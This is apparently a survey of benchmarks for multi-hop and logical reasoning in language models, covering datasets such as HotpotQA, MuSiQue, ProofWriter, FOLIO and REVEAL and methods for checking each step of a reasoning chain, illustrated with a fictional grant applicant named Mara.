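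XLNet, a language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, or about three quarters, leaving 17.5, about the same as for the much simpler baseline. On a score that combines answers with supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points better than the baseline, but only 3 of those points required connected reasoning.

The supporting-fact labels were no better at testing whether a model connects pieces of evidence. When the researchers trained XLNet on the divided inputs, its pooled predictions scored 91.2 F1 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 F1 for supporting sentences. A model can therefore identify most of the right evidence without using one piece to find another, which undermines the original reason for scoring the evidence it selects.

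Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, ran the same test on four models and got somewhat lower shares, between 62 and 66 percent of the answer score. They also tried to reduce the problem through training, but their method lowered BERT's disconnected answer score only from 47.5 to 45.5 and raised that of another model, DFGN, from 44.5 to 48.3. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are better evidence about the dataset than about any model in use today.

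The test doesn't establish that XLNet skipped the inference on three quarters of its correct answers, because a reader can follow the intended route when it is available and still guess well when it isn't. The students scored 82.1 with a paragraph missing, so the test would probably classify most of their answers as disconnected, but that wouldn't show that students who had all ten paragraphs ignored the first hop. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model may behave differently when part of the context is missing.

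A model that could read only one paragraph at a time scored nearly the same on the divided inputs as on the full ones, as it should. The test was not also checked on a model known to connect its facts, because none was available.

The researchers also changed the dataset so that disconnected reasoning would score lower. Each question appears in three versions, two missing a supporting paragraph and one missing only a distractor, and the model must identify which version can be answered to get any credit. This reduced the answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. An auditor could do the same with contracts by removing a necessary clause and checking whether the model detects that the file no longer has enough information to answer the question.

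### MuSiQue builds the questions from the bottom up

HotpotQA's workers began with two paragraphs and tried to write a question that needed both. For *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined existing single-hop questions. According to *ConRAG* (2026), two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is an entity named in the second. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" joins a question about a man's place of death to one about the currency of that place. A joined question stays in the dataset only if each sub-question after the first requires the answer before it.

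MuSiQue's questions have two to four hops, and each comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors meant to be hard. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) explains that the dataset provides the titles of the supporting paragraphs, the sub-questions and their answers. It doesn't mark supporting sentences, but its annotations are closer to what an auditor of written steps needs because they include the intermediate conclusions.

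The method blocked many shortcuts. A single-hop model scored 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets, and the gap between human and machine scores was three times as large. But shortcuts remain possible, since a model that scored 67 on an earlier dataset would still score 37 after a 30-point drop. Trivedi and colleagues also made a stricter version that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones.

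Another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, protects some of its questions by leaving the intermediate step out of the wording. In *ConRAG*'s example, the question asks about a person's paternal grandfather, while the facts identify the person's father and the father's own father. The wording doesn't indicate that the reader should look for the father first.

Researchers still use MuSiQue, though often without its record of the steps. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the sub-questions to create training material, but scores only the final answers to the full questions.

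Recent scores on both datasets often come from a harder setting in which the system has to search for the paragraphs itself. *STEC* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports exact-match scores of 43.8 percent on HotpotQA and 19.3 percent on MuSiQue for a system that runs several searches and compares the evidence for each candidate answer. The 2018 baseline scored 24.7 percent on the same HotpotQA questions when it had to search. These figures are poor evidence of how well a current model combines paragraphs it already has, because they mix failures of search with failures of inference, and because Li and colleagues were comparing search methods, not the strongest models available.

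### Four hops, scored one at a time

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) extend MuSiQue's questions to four hops in *Omanic* and score each hop separately. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine parts of MuSiQue with new questions based on a database of facts, and required at least one hop to involve arithmetic, counting or dates. Ten students spent about 300 hours in total reviewing the questions, and 967 passed.

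One question asks for a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven people. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first when the models chose from four options and then when they had to produce the exact answer.

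| Model | Options, no steps | Options, with steps | Exact answer, no steps | Exact answer, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 27.1 |

Newer models may well do better. The multiple-choice options create a shortcut, so the scores are weaker evidence than they seem that writing out the steps helps. In the *Candida* example, all four options are Irish parties, so a model can skip Shaw and Ireland, work out the number 35, and check which party was founded in 1933. Gu and colleagues designed the chains to prevent shortcuts, but they took the options for the full question from its last hop, so the options in other questions probably reveal earlier answers in the same way.

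Exact-match scoring removes the answer options but can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. That may be why Claude's exact-match score fell when it wrote out its reasoning steps, even though its multiple-choice score rose by almost 18 points.

GPT-5.4 did worst on the last of the separate hops. Without written steps, it answered 85 to 87 percent of each of the first three sub-questions correctly, but only 66 percent of the last. With written steps, it answered 93 to 96 percent of the first three correctly and 80 percent of the last. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining several intermediate facts. Their example also fits a simpler explanation, that the last sub-question takes more than one hop. It asks which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968, which requires both a subtraction and a fact about party history.

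To see how far early mistakes spread, the researchers gave the models sub-questions that contained either the correct answers to the earlier ones or the model's own answers. Without written steps, the models got the last hop wrong 33.0 percent of the time when they relied on their own answers, 4.7 points more than with the correct ones. Mistakes carried over from earlier hops therefore explain only about a seventh of the errors at the last hop. The share could be larger for a contract, where no list of options would reveal the right country to a model that had got it wrong.

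Even when the models answered every sub-question correctly, they got only about 60 percent of the full questions right without written steps. Writing steps raised that figure by 21.9 points. When the models got three of the four sub-questions wrong, writing steps made almost no difference. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor, meaning that written steps help a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones.

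They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 10,000 machine-written questions of the same type. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 26 percent, about what guessing would give, to 54 percent. They conclude that it learned to reason across hops, and its average gain of 7.4 points on six other benchmarks lends some support to this. But its exact-match score rose only from 9.3 to 11.0 percent, so it may mostly have become better at choosing among options.

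### Answers from memory

Omanic appears to give the models no text to read, so a wrong answer can come from a missing fact or a faulty inference. When a test does supply the text, a model may still have learned the answer during training. HotpotQA uses Wikipedia text from October 2017, and language models now train on Wikipedia. A model could recall that Andrew Wood sang in Malfunkshun, give that answer, and then select the sentences that agree with it. It would get full marks for the answer and the evidence without having used the paragraphs to work out the answer.

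Recall can unfairly lower or raise a model's score on the other tests. In the test for disconnected reasoning, a model might remember the fact that the researchers removed and connect it properly to the one that remains. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test would unfairly penalise such a model. Recall would help a model resist Jiang and Bansal's false documents. A model that remembers that Peter Schmeichel was voted the best goalkeeper can dismiss the paragraph about a defender without connecting any facts. Resisting those documents would therefore be weaker evidence of multi-step inference for a current model than it was for the small models of 2019.

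An easy precaution is to ask the model each question without the paragraphs and set aside the questions it still answers correctly. This catches the obvious cases of answering from memory, but a model that fails a question without the text may still rely partly on memory when the text prompts it.

For the grant in Aldery, no model can have learned in training when Mara moved or paid her fees, but it could have learned how such schemes usually work. If most towns require two years of residence, a model might apply that rule without having read it in the file, and its answer would be right until Aldery changed the requirement to three years. Tests that invent both the facts and the rules give a model much less opportunity to rely on prior knowledge.

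## Logic tests in which every proof is known

### Generating a problem along with its proof

A program that invents the facts and rules of a problem can also work out every proof. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built a dataset called RuleTaker in this way. Their program goes through four stages:

1. It draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, in a formal language.
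2. It applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records how it reached each conclusion.
3. It picks some conclusions as true statements, and makes false ones by negating conclusions or picking statements it couldn't derive.
4. It turns everything into English with sentence templates.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, extended RuleTaker so that models also had to write the proof. One of their problems, in shortened form, looks like this:

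1. Charlie is blue.
2. Charlie is big.
3. Erin is young.
4. If someone is blue then they are kind.
5. Kind people are young.
6. If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
7. If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

Is Charlie quiet? The proof is a tree, in which each conclusion follows from the lines indented below it:

```
Charlie is quiet          (by rule 6)
├── Charlie is big        (fact 2)
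└── Charlie is young      (by rule 5)
    └── Charlie is kind   (by rule 4)
        └── Charlie is blue   (fact 1)
```

The longest path uses three rules, so the proof has a depth of three. HotpotQA's labels would list the five statements the proof needs, but not the conclusions in between. With the tree, a program can check each step a model writes and find the first error.

Whether Erin is quiet depends on how we treat statements that can't be proved, because nothing in the list shows that Erin is kind. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that can't be proved with the rules is false, so Erin isn't kind, is therefore big by rule 7, and is quiet by rule 6. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown". ProofWriter has a version for each assumption. The sound chain for Mara also relies on an unstated closed-world assumption, that no new fee fell due in June because the file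 didn't mention one.

### Training on shallow proofs and testing on deep ones

RuleTaker has five sets of 100,000 questions, with proofs up to a depth of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5. A depth of 0 means that the text states the answer. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to answer true or false. It answered 97.6 percent of the depth-5 questions correctly after training on proofs up to depth 3, but 37.2 percent after training only up to depth 2.

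That second figure is worse than a coin toss, which shows how easily scores by depth can mislead. A model trained only on depth 0 scored even lower, 11 percent at depth 5, because it had learned to label every statement false unless the text contained it, and most of the deep statements were true. ProofWriter's open-world version has a similar problem. According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), the share of questions whose answer is "unknown" falls from 69 percent at depth 0 to 3 percent at depth 5. A model that always answered "unknown" would seem to get much worse at reasoning as the proofs got deeper.

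Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences one at a time from problems whose statement was true. If every proof needed the deleted sentence, the model's answer should have changed to "false", but it did in only 81 percent of these cases. The same model had answered 99 percent of the original problems correctly. They left negation out of this test because, with negation, deleting a sentence can make a statement true, as deleting Aldery's fee rule would for a resident who owes money.

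In ProofWriter, a proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches one of the recorded proofs. The dataset lists all the proofs, more than 3,000 for some questions, so a model isn't penalised for finding an unusual one. Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of producing a proof with T5. The first model wrote the answer and the whole proof at once. The second derived one new conclusion at a time. A program added each conclusion to the text and ran the model again until nothing new followed, then looked for the question among the conclusions. The table gives percentages for the open-world version at depth 5, after training up to depth 3.

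| Method | Right answer | Right proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 93.7 | 35.1 |
| One conclusion at a time | 98.8 | 86.4 |

The gap between the methods is five points for answers and ten times as large for proofs, so an auditor who looked only at the answers would miss most of the difference. When the researchers also asked the whole-proof model about each step of its correct depth-5 proofs as a separate question, its answers supported every step in fewer than half of those proofs.

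Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs from the second method faithful because the answer comes from conclusions the model actually derived. These proofs satisfy causal dependence better than an ordinary chain of thought does, although they don't explain how the model made any single step. The method is also wasteful because the program derives everything that follows from the text before it looks for the answer. This is feasible for a dozen short rules but hardly for a long contract.

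### Valid steps in the wrong direction

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) presents PrOntoQA, a generated dataset in which most categories have invented names such as "wumpus", so a model can't recall anything about them. Every proof repeats a single pattern: if all members of one category belong to another, and an individual belongs to the first, then it also belongs to the second. The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate a model's chain of thought back into logic and classify each step.

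Suppose the task is to prove that Fae the cat isn't herbivorous, and the text states that cats are carnivores, that carnivores aren't herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals. The step "Fae is a carnivore" is valid and useful. "Fae is a mammal" is also valid, but it leads away from the goal, so Saparov and He call it misleading. "Every carnivore is a cat" is invalid.

They tested models from the GPT-3 family on proofs of one, three and five hops, with 400 problems each. In the five-hop problems with invented names, 93.2 percent of the steps by the best model, InstructGPT, were strictly valid and 5.9 percent were invalid. Yet its accuracy fell to chance when the text listed the rules in the opposite order to the proof. The first mistake in a failed proof was usually a valid but misleading step, and the longer the model stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. A checker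 that tested only validity would have correctly approved these steps, because the model's error was in choosing them.

Saparov and He also wrote problems with real category names, some with true rules and some with false ones such as "All mammals are cats". The model was only slightly less accurate with false rules than with invented names. It was much more accurate with true rules, and did as well on five hops as on three, apparently because it could skip steps it already knew. Scores on familiar material therefore probably overstate how well a model would apply a town's own rules.

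They conclude that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning, because it rose and fell with their most lenient measure of proof accuracy across 48 experiments. Answer accuracy is a reasonable way to compare models or settings, but it is less useful to an auditor with a single file, who needs to know whether a particular right answer came with a sound proof.

### Proofs that people wrote

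The language in these datasets is very plain. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators instead wrote proof trees for school science questions. The resulting dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps in total. For a question on why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, one step goes from "mosquitoes eat animal blood" to the conclusion that animals are a source of food for mosquitoes. Each step has to be something a person would normally infer, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

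A version of T5 trained on these trees produced a perfect tree for 35 percent of questions when given only the sentences it needed. This fell to 26 percent when irrelevant sentences were added to make 30 in all, and to 3 percent when the model had to search a large collection of facts. The irrelevant sentences mainly hurt the model's choice of starting sentences. The share of trees that used exactly the right ones fell from 89 to 49 percent.

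These scores are too low because the annotators recorded only one tree per question. When people rated 50 of the trees from the easiest version, they accepted 58 percent, while automatic scoring accepted about 36 percent. Generated problems avoid this kind of error.

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined natural wording with formal logic. Annotators wrote 1,430 conclusions about 487 short sets of premises and translated each sentence into first-order logic, which can express "all", "some", "not" and "or". A theorem prover confirmed whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown. In one example, Tom is a wild turkey, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom isn't any of the first five, so he must be the sixth.

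GPT-4 got 64 percent of the answers on FOLIO right, and 69 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Computer science students who knew formal logic scored 96 percent. Community college and high school students with no training in logic scored 62 percent, about the same as GPT-4. But FOLIO scores only the final answer, and with three options a guess is right a third of the time.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *P-FOLIO*, added human-written proofs of up to 20 steps to FOLIO. They read GPT-4's proofs and found faulty reasoning behind 10.7 percent of its right answers. GPT-4 usually got the answer right when the human proof had one to five steps, about half the time with six to ten, and never with 16 or more. The figures for long proofs are unreliable because only 55 of the 1,430 proofs have more than ten steps.

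GPT-4 also judged whether single steps from the human proofs were true, and all of them were. Even when it explained itself first, it rejected 13 percent of the steps that used common rules of inference and 20 percent of those that used more complicated ones. If errors were independent, a checker that rejected 13 percent of true steps would flag about three quarters of sound ten-step proofs. The test doesn't measure how many false steps GPT-4 would have caught, because it contained none.

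Human proofs also contain mistakes. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, two consecutive steps each seem to cite a premise that belongs to the other. Both conclusions are true, but neither follows from the premises cited for it. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tests P-FOLIO for this kind of fault by translating its steps into formulas, and notes that other researchers have reported errors in FOLIO's formulas. So FOLIO and P-FOLIO are not quite as certain to be correct as generated proofs.

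### Which failures remain

The tests separate several kinds of failure. The table gives an example of each, based on an imaginary longer file about Mara.

| Failure | Example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The model loses track in a long series of cross-references | RuleTaker, ProofWriter |
| Choice among valid steps | It works out that Mara may vote, which is true but doesn't help | PrOntoQA |
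| Irrelevant rules | It applies the residence rule for parking permits | EntailmentBank, with and without extra sentences |
| Negation | It treats "no record of a fee" as a record of no fee | ProofWriter's two versions |
| Quantifiers | It reads "some residents are exempt" as "all residents are exempt" | FOLIO contains these, mixed with other patterns |
| Proof by cases | Mara either paid the fee or had it waived, and the model fails to see that she owes nothing either way | PrOntoQA-OOD, a successor to PrOntoQA |
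| Proof by contradiction | Anyone in debt gets a reminder and Mara got none, but the model can't rule out a debt | PrOntoQA-OOD |
| Clash with common knowledge | Aldery requires three years, and the model applies the usual two | PrOntoQA's false rules |

The strongest reasoning models largely no longer struggle with proofs of five or ten steps. *QMFOL* (2026) generates problems with quantifiers and varies their depth from 5 to 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, did about as well on the deepest problems as on the shallowest, while other models did worse as depth increased. A problem labelled "depth 20" may take fewer steps if it also has a shorter proof. For example, if Charlie's problem also stated that he was young, rules 4 and 5 would be unnecessary. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) therefore counts mandatory steps, which every proof must include, and generates some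 problems with exactly one proof. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) sets its problems in the programming language Prolog and makes every fact and rule necessary for the proof, so a model can't solve a problem using only a few of them.

The length of a problem also matters. In *CogniLoad* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 97 percent on puzzles with 20 statements to 27 percent on puzzles with 250. *CogniLoad* can vary the share of irrelevant statements independently of length, but these two figures don't show how much of the fall those statements caused.

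Models can now look much further ahead before they start choosing the wrong branch. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on problems where it had to choose among 2 to 16 branches. Its choices were no better than chance when it had to look 300 or more steps ahead. Few case files require looking nearly that far, and newer models may search further. The paper also tested reasoning models on a task closer to auditing, checking real mathematical proofs for errors. Their performance again dropped abruptly as the proofs got deeper, though noise in the data accounts for some of the mistakes.

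Models also still make invalid steps. *LogicGraph* (2026) sets problems that have several correct proofs. Models rarely misunderstood the sentences, but they often drew conclusions that didn't follow, or that needed more premises than they had, as in the missing-rule chain. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a test of proof checking. The researchers planted errors in some proofs written by a theorem prover, but left the proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models unchanged because those already contained errors.

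The two strongest models in *QMFOL* handled quantifiers well. But the paper breaks its results down only by depth, width and type of conclusion, so the results don't show how often a quantifier caused the other models' errors.

These newer results don't give separate figures for negation, for proof by cases or contradiction, or for rules that conflict with common knowledge, so they don't show how far current models have improved on each. P-FOLIO can't supply the figures for cases and contradiction, because its annotators weren't allowed to use either. The Prolog test uses a programming language partly to keep models from relying on what they already know, so its designers evidently still consider that a risk.

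### From Charlie to a contract

Logic tests can use much simpler language than documents such as contracts. *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework* (2025) reports that, by a standard readability formula, ProofWriter's English is at the level of the first or second year of school and FOLIO's is at the sixth to eighth. In both, the wording gets hardly any harder as the number of hops increases. In another dataset, RepublicQA, the language and the logic get harder together, and accuracy fell from 43 percent to zero. This is consistent with the idea that difficult wording makes deep reasoning worse, but because both change at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

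Much of the work with a real file comes before any step that these tests would grade. Someone has to decide, for example, what counts as living in Aldery, or whether a disputed fee is "owed". The templates settle such questions in advance, so a high score on generated problems is little evidence that a model can settle them itself.

These tests use artificial language because only it lets a program check each step without relying on anyone's judgement. A failure is informative because vague wording can't explain it. A model that overlooks a rule in a list of short sentences is unlikely to be more reliable when the same rule is in a subordinate clause on page 30. Success is much weaker evidence, since the model may still misread ordinary text.

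Some experiments have tested whether models can handle other wording, mostly with small models. Clark and colleagues paid people to rephrase RuleTaker's template sentences, so "Alan is blue" might become a remark that Alan often feels rather blue. A model trained only on the template sentences scored 67 percent on the rephrased problems overall and 25 percent at depth 4. A model also trained on rephrased sentences scored 99 percent overall and 90 percent at depth 4. Rephrasing hadn't changed the logic, so the wording had caused most of the first model's errors.

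Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on P-FOLIO and tested it on three other logic datasets. Its accuracy on PrOntoQA rose from 65 to 81 percent. Training on FOLIO's answers without the proofs raised it to 76 percent, so the proofs added only five percentage points. All three datasets use simple language too, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to contracts or case notes.

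Clark and colleagues also tested their models on rules that people wrote independently of the dataset. One set is a classic puzzle about exceptions, in which birds can fly unless they are abnormal, and ostriches are abnormal. Every model trained on problems that needed at least one step of inference got 39 or 40 of the 40 questions right. For another set, the researchers wrote rules about electrical circuits by hand and used a program to generate the circuits. The model trained on the deepest proofs scored above 90 percent on three versions of this set but only 77 percent on the most complex one, partly because its training problems contained few questions of the kind it got wrong.

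Aldery's office could copy the circuit design. Someone would translate its rules into logic once, and a program would generate thousands of fictional residents with different moving dates and debts. The program would then compute the right answer for each resident and identify which rules that answer depends on, while the model would have to work from the office's original wording.

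## Checking each written step against the text and the earlier steps

A program that generates a logic problem can compare a model's steps with a recorded proof. Mara's file has no such proof, so a step checker has to judge each step using the file and the rest of the chain.

### The false-date chain, step by step

The chain that dates Mara's move to 2021 has four sentences, but some of them make several claims, so a checker that takes one claim at a time has six steps to check. For each step, it has to find the premises, which are the sentences in the file and the earlier steps that the step relies on. It then tests grounding if the step takes a fact from the file, and validity if the step draws a conclusion.

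| Step | Premises | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mara moved to Aldery in March 2021 | Sentence 3 | Grounding | Fails: the file gives March 2023 |
| 2. By 30 June 2025 she will have lived there for more than four years | Step 1, sentence 5 | Validity | Passes |
| 3. She meets the residence rule | Step 2, sentence 1 | Validity | Passes |
| 4. She paid her last outstanding fee in May 2025 | Sentence 4 | Grounding | Passes |
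| 5. She owes nothing on 30 June, so the exclusion does not apply | Step 4, sentence 2 | Validity | Passes, if no new fee fell due |
| 6. The answer is yes | Steps 3 and 5 | Validity | Passes |

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, separated the two tests in much the same way to build REVEAL, a dataset of labelled reasoning chains. In one task, annotators judged whether conclusions followed, treating every stated fact as true. In another, they compared each stated fact with passages from Wikipedia. Checking a fact takes close reading of a single passage, while checking an inference means looking for gaps or errors in the whole argument. Jacovi and colleagues found that these two ways of thinking can interfere with each other.

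Steps 2, 3 and 6 are harder to label because they are valid but rely on the wrong date. In REVEAL, all three would count as logically correct. If an earlier inference had been wrong, rather than an earlier fact, the later inferences would get no label. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) presents BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset whose annotators stopped at the first error because a later step can be a correct deduction from a mistake. ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark, also records only where the first error is.

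Process reward models, which learn to score each step of a solution, usually follow a harsher rule, under which a chain that contains an error counts as wrong however it continues. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a step after an error is not clearly correct or incorrect on its own, so they label the chain up to that step instead of the step itself. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the same rule for human annotators, who look for the first significant error and so mark everything after it as incorrect. Under this rule step 4 is "incorrect" even though the file confirms that Mara paid in May 2025, so the label would mislead an auditor who took it as a finding about her fees.

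A checker can avoid this by recording the premises of every step, which turns the chain into a graph, as in premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC). In Mara's chain, the error spreads from step 1 to steps 2, 3 and 6 but doesn't affect the two steps about fees. This only works if the recorded premises are the right ones.

| Convention | Steps 2 and 3 | Steps 4 and 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the logic as if the facts were true (REVEAL) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
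| Stop at the first error (BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench) | No label | No label | No label |
| Count everything after an error as wrong (process reward models) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Follow the premises (PARC) | Inherit the error | Correct | Inherits the error |

Step 3 is also true, even though it depends on a false date. With the graph, an auditor can replace 2021 with 2023 and redo only the steps that use the date. "Four years" becomes "two years" and nothing else changes, so the error did no harm in this case.

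The harsher rule also fits reasoning models poorly, since they often correct themselves. If a chain gave a date as 2021 and then corrected it to 2023, the date in the file, the rule would still count everything after the first date as wrong. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis, though they think their method can be extended to it.

### What people found when they labelled steps

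The main part of REVEAL has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps. Three language models wrote the chains for questions from four datasets, including MuSiQue, and five people labelled each chain. Only 200 chains were correct throughout. In 77 percent of chains, at least one step was not fully supported by the Wikipedia passages, and 18.5 percent contained a logical error.

The first figure overstates how often the models got facts wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 19 were false. The other 21 were true, but the passages were irrelevant or didn't establish the claim without further knowledge. This is less of a problem for a checker in Aldery, because the file is the only source that counts.

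These numbers also exclude the 18 percent of chains that Jacovi and colleagues set aside because at least one step had no label with three of the five votes. Of the 52 disputed logical steps, 15 followed an invalid inference, so inherited errors confused people as well, even with a written rule for handling them. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

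Annotators agreed almost perfectly on BIG-Bench Mistake, with agreement between 0.979 and 0.998 on the four tasks that people labelled. A program labelled most of a fifth task, on matching brackets. Tyen and colleagues had chosen tasks with clear-cut mistakes, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that change hands. People agreed much less in REVEAL when judging whether a passage fully supports a sentence. This is discouraging for auditing answers about documents, because a checker can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels it is compared with.

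BIG-Bench Mistake has 2,186 reasoning chains, all generated by Google's PaLM 2. Most of them end in a wrong answer because the researchers wanted plenty of mistakes. In the logical deduction task, 255 chains had a wrong answer and 45 had a right one, but 294 contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came with faulty reasoning. Right answers with faulty reasoning therefore aren't confined to mathematics.

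*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, by far the largest dataset in this section, with about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), in the phase that produced about 95 percent of the labels, an early process reward model ranked many solutions to each problem, and annotators labeled the wrong solutions that it ranked highest. This made good use of the annotators' time, but it means that the share of wrong steps in PRM800K doesn't measure how often models make mistakes.

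Annotators for PRM800K had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time before they could take part. This entry test doesn't support the inference by Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Most annotators probably did better than the minimum, and the test can't set an upper limit on their errors in later work.

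*ProcessBench* (2024) is much smaller, at 3,400 solutions, and is used to test checkers. Half of the solutions reach the right answer, and annotators found an error in 521 of those 1,700. The share with an error is 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on the harder MATH set, 32.2 percent on a set of olympiad problems, and 51.8 percent on the hardest set, which is the figure Lee and Hockenmaier cite.

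A checker taking this test has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. Suppose it finds the exact first error in 60 percent of flawed chains and approves 90 percent of sound ones:

> score = 2 × 60 × 90 / (60 + 90) = 72

A checker that approved everything would get 0 on flawed chains and 100 on sound ones. An ordinary average would give it 50, but the harmonic mean gives it 0. The score differs from the share of chains judged correctly, which depends on how many are flawed. If one chain in ten had an error, the checker in the earlier example would be right 87 percent of the time.

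### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model estimates whether a passage supports a statement, which suits it to checking a reasoning step against the text. On REVEAL, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters scored 88.4 F1 (averaged over the two possible verdicts) at deciding whether a passage supported a step. This was slightly better than PaLM 2, a far larger model that had only been given examples in its prompt. The entailment model did much worse than PaLM 2 at deciding whether a step followed from earlier ones, scoring 47.3 to PaLM 2's 77.6.

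LLM judges can do both checks, but the ones that Jacovi and colleagues tested too often accepted faulty logic. Most of them had an F1 above 85 on correct steps and only about 33 to 47 on incorrect ones. The judges had more trouble with logic than with facts, whereas the reverse was true of the models that wrote the chains. An LLM judge's approval is therefore least reliable when a step looks like an inference.

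On REVEAL, GPT-3 scored 35.6 when it judged whole chains and 71.9 when a program combined its verdicts on single steps. But four fifths of REVEAL's chains are flawed, which favours a checker that readily flags errors. Tyen and colleagues found that judging step by step made models much worse at recognising chains without mistakes, probably because every extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm. In an office whose chains are mostly sound, these false alarms would matter far more than the REVEAL score suggests.

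Newer models are much better at finding mistakes. Tyen and colleagues' best result on BIG-Bench Mistake was 52.9 percent, from GPT-4. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the test with reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of chains for which a model found the exact first mistake or correctly reported none.

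| Task | GPT-4, whole chain at once | GPT-4, best of three methods | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 |

von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with the first column, which makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it nearly matched o3 at tracking objects. The same method got only 10 percent on logical deduction, though, and no single way of prompting GPT-4 came close to o3 overall. o3 has itself been overtaken since, so its 64 percent on word sorting shouldn't be taken as the limit of what current models can do.

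### Process reward models

A process reward model reads the question and the steps so far, and estimates for each step the probability that it is correct. These estimates also indicate where the first error is likely to be. In the version used by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the probability that step j is the first error is

> p(j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁ × (1 − cⱼ)

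where each c is the estimated probability that the step is correct. If a chain has three steps with estimates of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.05, at step 2 with 0.57 and at step 3 with 0.04. With probability 0.34 there is no error at all. The model would report step 2.

Training such a model takes labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. A common substitute, used for the Math-Shepherd dataset, is to cut a solution off after each step, have a language model complete it many times, and score the step by how many completions reach the right answer. As Pisano and Navigli point out, this measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is correct. In the false-date chain, a competent model continuing from "Mara moved to Aldery in March 2021" will reach the right answer, "yes", nearly every time, so the step with the false date would get an almost perfect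 score.

Jia and colleagues use only the final answer as a label and have the model infer which steps are wrong, on the principle that a chain is correct if and only if every step is. But flawed chains that happen to reach the right answer would then count as sound in training. Jia and colleagues also found that when they trained on the highest error estimate in each chain, the model learned to give a meaningful score only at the end, because the full chain already contains everything needed to judge the answer. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that includes every step but gives suspicious steps more weight.

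Machine-made labels still seem to be a poor substitute for human labels when the task is to locate errors. In the ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result, and one trained on estimated labels did very badly.

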